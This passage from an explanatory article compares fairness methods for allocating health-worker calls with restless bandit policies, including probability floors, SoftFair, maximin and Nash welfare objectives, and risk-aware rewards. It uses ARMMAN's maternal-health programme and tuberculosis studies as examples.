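| Rule | Calls to A, B, C | Weeks A, B, C listen | Gain kept |
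| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Index policy, no floor | 83%, 0%, 17% | 68.9%, 40.0%, 73.9% | 100% |
| B gets the call in a random 10% of weeks | 74%, 10%, 16% | 66.8%, 40.9%, 73.1% | 95% |
| B gets 10% of calls, only when A and C are both listening | 73%, 10%, 17% | 67.5%, 40.9%, 73.8% | 98% |
| 10% chance each every week, index for the rest | 68%, 10%, 22% | 64.9%, 40.9%, 73.8% | 91% |
| ProbFair, no floor | 90%, 0%, 10% | 69.1%, 40.0%, 69.1% | 87% |
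| ProbFair, 10% floor | 80%, 10%, 10% | 66.7%, 40.9%, 69.1% | 83% |
| Equal lottery | 33% each | 52.9%, 43.0%, 74.4% | 65% |

Giving B one call in ten reduces the gain by 5% if the weeks are random, but by only 2% if the planner waits for weeks when A and C are both listening. A strict deadline would probably reduce the gain about as much as random timing, because it can fall in a week when A has just stopped listening.

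ProbFair loses more by ignoring whether mothers are listening than by imposing a floor. It loses 13% of the gain without a floor, and the 10% floor takes away another 4 percentage points. The loss from ignoring states was only 2.6% in Herlihy and colleagues' simulation, where the planner learned a patient's state only by serving that patient and so had less information to lose. ARMMAN's records show every week who is listening, so assigning some calls by lottery and the rest by the index would probably suit it better than giving each mother a fixed chance of a call.

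For example, guaranteeing each of ARMMAN's 597 high-risk mothers a 5% chance of a call each week would take about 30 of the 71 weekly calls and leave 41 for the index. But this floor alone would give each of them only a 40% chance of at least one call in ten weeks, so many would still go uncalled.

### Probabilities without a floor

SoftFair, from Li and Varakantham's soft-fairness paper, makes selection random without setting a minimum. For each person, it estimates $\lambda_i$, the long-run value of serving them now instead of not serving them. The chance of being drawn first is

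$$\frac{e^{c\lambda_i}}{\sum_j e^{c\lambda_j}},$$

and the planner draws again until $K$ people have been chosen. A large $c$ brings this close to hard top-K selection, and a small $c$ brings it close to an equal lottery.

The method guarantees that a person never has a better chance of being served than someone whose service is worth more. The guarantee covers the order of people's chances but not their size. Suppose a call is worth 0.49 for A, 0.08 for B and 0.35 for C. With $c=2$, their chances are 46%, 20% and 34%. With $c=20$, the guarantee still holds, but B's chance falls to about 0.03%, or one call every 74 years.

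In a simulation of 100 sleep-apnoea patients with ten services per period, SoftFair kept 93% of the benefit of an index policy with no fairness constraint. Li and Varakantham measured the spread of services by entropy. SoftFair's entropy was 4.27, equivalent to dividing the services equally among about 72 people. A policy that looked only one period ahead kept 98% of the benefit, but its entropy was 2.67, equivalent to an equal division among about 14 people.

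Spreading the service sacrificed little benefit here, partly because the patients were similar. Random selection kept 79% of the benefit, compared with 50% in Herlihy and colleagues' more varied population. Li and Varakantham's theoretical bound does not rule out large losses in harder cases. For one service per period and $c=2$, it allows a loss of almost a quarter of the largest possible total reward.

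### Changing the objective across groups

*Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* criticises equal access as a goal. In its example, a diabetes programme has a few blood-sugar monitors to lend. One group of patients would improve quickly with a monitor, a second more slowly, and a third would improve without one. Sharing the monitors equally wastes some on the third group, while maximising total improvement neglects the second. The paper proposes judging a policy by each group's results instead.

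Let $V_g(K_g)$ be the total reward that group $g$ can earn with $K_g$ calls per period, and let $n_g$ be its size. The maximin objective helps the group with the lowest average:

$$\max_{K_1,K_2,\dots}\ \min_g \frac{V_g(K_g)}{n_g}, \qquad \sum_g K_g = K.$$

The Nash welfare objective maximises the product of the groups' rewards, or equivalently the sum of their logarithms:

$$\max_{K_1,K_2,\dots}\ \prod_g V_g(K_g), \qquad \sum_g K_g = K.$$

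The paper illustrates the difference with two calls and two equally large groups, where $V_1(b) = 2b+1$ and $V_2(b)=4(b+1)$:

| Objective | Calls to groups 1 and 2 | Rewards of groups 1 and 2 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest total | 0 and 2 | 1 and 12 | 13 |
| Nash welfare | 1 and 1 | 3 and 8 | 11 |
| Maximin | 2 and 0 | 5 and 4 | 9 |

Both objectives have simple algorithms in which the planner assigns calls one at a time. For maximin, she gives each call to the group whose average is currently lowest. For Nash welfare, she gives it to the group for which the logarithm of the average would rise most.

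Nash welfare has an unwanted bias towards small groups, because one call raises a small group's total by a larger proportion. The paper corrects this by adding copies of existing members until all groups are the same size, dividing the calls, and then scaling the numbers back. This relies on a conjecture, which held up in the paper's experiments, that doubling both a group's size and its calls roughly doubles its reward.

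In a synthetic test with 100 arms and 20 services per period, maximin made average results across groups about 20 times more equal than the usual index policy, and corrected Nash welfare made them about ten times more equal. Neither lost much total reward. With 33 services, maximin wasted some on groups that hardly responded, a problem that Nash welfare largely avoided.

In a simulated maternal-health programme with 200 mothers and 60 calls per period, the equity policies made average results two to four times more equal and reduced the total reward by at most 15%. The 60 calls could reach 30% of the mothers each period, compared with 3.3% in Jain and colleagues' simulation, so the reduction could be quite different for ARMMAN.

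With these objectives, the designer doesn't have to guess how large each group's reward gap should be, but they don't solve the problem of the 388 high-risk mothers. Once the algorithm has divided the calls between groups, the planner uses the ordinary index within each group. If A and B are both in the high-risk group, A gets all of the group's calls. The equality measure uses group averages, so it wouldn't show that B was excluded.

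Treating every mother as a separate group would bring B into the calculation, but the allocation depends heavily on the objective. If each mother has a fixed weekly chance of a call, as in ProbFair, Nash welfare gives A about 90% of the calls, C about 10% and B none. Maximin gives B 82% and A 18%, so that both listen in 47% of weeks. This achieves only 41% of the index policy's gain, because B continues to get calls when they help her little.

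### Bending the reward curve

Another approach keeps a single reward for everyone but gives extra weight to improvements among people who are doing badly. Mate, Perrault and Tambe (2021), in *Risk-Aware Interventions in Public Health*, studied tuberculosis patients whose state the planner sees only when a health worker calls. The usual reward is the planner's belief $b$, the estimated chance that a patient is taking the medicine. To protect neglected patients, they used

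$$\rho(b) = -e^{\lambda(1-b)}, \qquad \lambda = 20.$$

This curve is very steep at low beliefs. Raising a patient's $b$ from 0.1 to 0.3 earns about 160,000 times as much as raising it from 0.7 to 0.9, whereas the usual reward treats the two as equal. (Mate and colleagues call the curve "risk-seeking", although economists would normally call a curve of this shape risk-averse.)

The curve would not change how mothers are ranked in ARMMAN's two-state model. The planner observes whether each mother is listening, so $b$ is always 0 or 1, and the curve only raises every mother's reward gap to $\rho(1)-\rho(0) = e^{20}-1$, or about 485 million.

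A bent curve can change the ranking of patients when the state is uncertain, because two patients can then be at different points on the curve. It could also do so with three or more observed states, because it changes the ratio between the reward gaps.

Mate and colleagues used records from Mumbai to simulate 100 patients for 180 days, with 20 calls a day. Under the usual reward, an average of 9.1 patients took their medicine on fewer than 5% of days. The curved reward cut this to 4.6, close to the 4.1 that would remain if health workers called every patient every day. This is impressive for the worst-off patients, but the method doesn't guarantee any patient a chance of being called. In Herlihy and colleagues' simulation with different patients, the same curve kept 85.1% of the index policy's benefit and lowered unevenness only from 100 to 95.8.

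Rewarding beliefs also has a conceptual problem. If the planner cares only about whether patients take their medicine, a patient with a 50% chance of taking it should earn a reward halfway between those for a patient who certainly does and one who certainly doesn't. A curved reward function gives a different value, so it partly rewards what the planner knows about patients rather than how they are doing.

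### Calls that help people little

The main objection to a floor is the utilitarian argument for concentrating calls. When B gets a random 10% of the calls, her listening rises by 0.9 percentage points, while A's and C's fall by 2.9 points combined. A designer who cares only about total listening should therefore reject such a floor.

Herlihy and colleagues reply that a planner decides who gets the service but controls the results only indirectly. They therefore aim for equal opportunity, and warn that insisting on equal results could sacrifice a lot of total benefit when people differ greatly. The example supports this warning, since maximin loses more than half the gain, while a 10% floor loses 5% to 9% if the planner otherwise follows the index.

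They also argue that a policy has to be acceptable to the people who carry it out. Many clinicians report distress when shortages force them to refuse a patient a useful treatment altogether, and some improvise. If health workers abandoned the index and called everyone in turn, the programme could lose much more of its benefit than it would with a floor. In Herlihy and colleagues' test, calling everyone in turn kept 57% of the benefit, compared with about 81% to 91% for the floors in the table.

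The case for a floor is stronger when a mother may rank low only because of a noisy estimate, since the calls she gets would help correct that estimate. The case is weaker for people who do well without help, but a floor doesn't have to include them. ARMMAN could limit the floor to high-risk mothers who have stopped listening.
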